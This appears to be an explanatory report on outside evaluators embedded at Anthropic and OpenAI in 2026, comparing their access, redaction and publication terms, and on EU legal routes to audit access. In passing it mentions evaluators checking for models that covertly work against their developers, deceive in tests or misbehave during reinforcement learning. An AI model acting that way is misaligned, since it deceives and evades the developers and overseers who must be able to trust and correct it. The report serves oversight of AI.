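On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

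A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations and their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

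The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms at OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and a statement by Apollo that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Employee-like access for six people | Four claims about training, tests, internal use and detection; six people for four months | Selected internal tests and a handful of models; six weeks from early December |
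| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Right to publish** | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

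Under its terms, Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but the public will learn nothing specific about that model. Apollo's argument about internal use suggests that such models deserve the most attention. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is part of the organisation under review. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

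Critics were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

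Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. The public should not count it as independent oversight, though it may still be useful.

The agreement with Anthropic is broader, but the report METR published on 5 November shows its limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and describe in general terms what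 was missing.

Those rights are valuable because they at least show readers how much they must take on trust from METR. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. An outsider cannot judge whether METR chose the best interpretation. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

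The contrast with METR's report earlier in the year suggests that the amount of redaction depends heavily on the question being studied. The companies could let METR discuss misbehaving agents without revealing much about how they build models, but discussing how fast a company's research is moving, and why, would reveal information its rivals want.

The evaluators' access did reveal something the public could not have found out alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two"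 would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate but misleading, and checking the underlying data for missing records would not have revealed this.

### What EU law adds

All of these agreements are voluntary, but from the end of December 2026 researchers will have a legal right to request data about ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. Conversation logs are not public, so applicants would have to go through a Digital Services Coordinator. If a researcher applied in January 2027 and OpenAI used every opportunity to object, the procedure could last until about the end of August, even if the coordinator never extended a deadline.

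The Act fits some AI audits much better than others. A study of how ChatGPT answers teenagers who mention self-harm resembles the platform studies that lawmakers had in mind. A request for model weights, or for tests of a model that OpenAI has not released, would be harder to tie to the service that the Commission designated. OpenAI would also almost certainly object that such a request endangered its trade secrets.

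The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI models directly, gives outside researchers no similar right to apply for access. Its Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. Outside researchers can gain access under the Act only if the Commission appoints them. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since August 2026. Under a voluntary code of practice linked to the Act, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, developers of the most capable models also promise some independent evaluators free access to released versions of those models.

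### Technology or power

OpenMined thinks that privacy technology removes the main obstacle to outside audits. It also argues that software that enforces confidentiality makes truly independent audits possible on a large scale, because the parties no longer depend on legal agreements to keep secrets. The enclave pilot is the best evidence for this from AI, since it offers a way to test a model without either side seeing what the other wants to hide.

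The events of 2026 lend the argument some support. Companies that worry about evaluators carrying secrets to a rival would have less reason to worry if the evaluators never saw the secrets. The worry has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Software could also give far more researchers access than the few who can work in a company's office.

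The opposing view is that evaluators mainly lack legal power, independence and money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks that the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. These ties do not show that METR softens its criticism. In its May review, METR told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate, and in its November report it disclosed the extent of the redactions.

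The companies themselves acknowledge that money is a problem. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that it said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A nonprofit that refuses payment, as Transluce does, has to find the money elsewhere.

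The evidence better supports the second view. Better software would not have let Transluce publish results about unreleased models, or let Apollo's team talk to any employee who approached it. Nor would it have prevented Anthropic from removing evidence from METR's report, because the evidence itself was secret. OpenAI could promise employee-like access in September and offer much less in November because nobody could enforce the promise.

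Legal power can be slow to produce results, as the slow start of researcher vetting under the Digital Services Act shows. A law for AI audits would need a regulator with enough staff to enforce it, and funding that does not come from a contract with the company under audit. Technology would then have a narrower but still useful role. A regulator that can compel a developer to answer questions about its chat logs has good reason to use remote execution, because it would not have to hold millions of private conversations itself.
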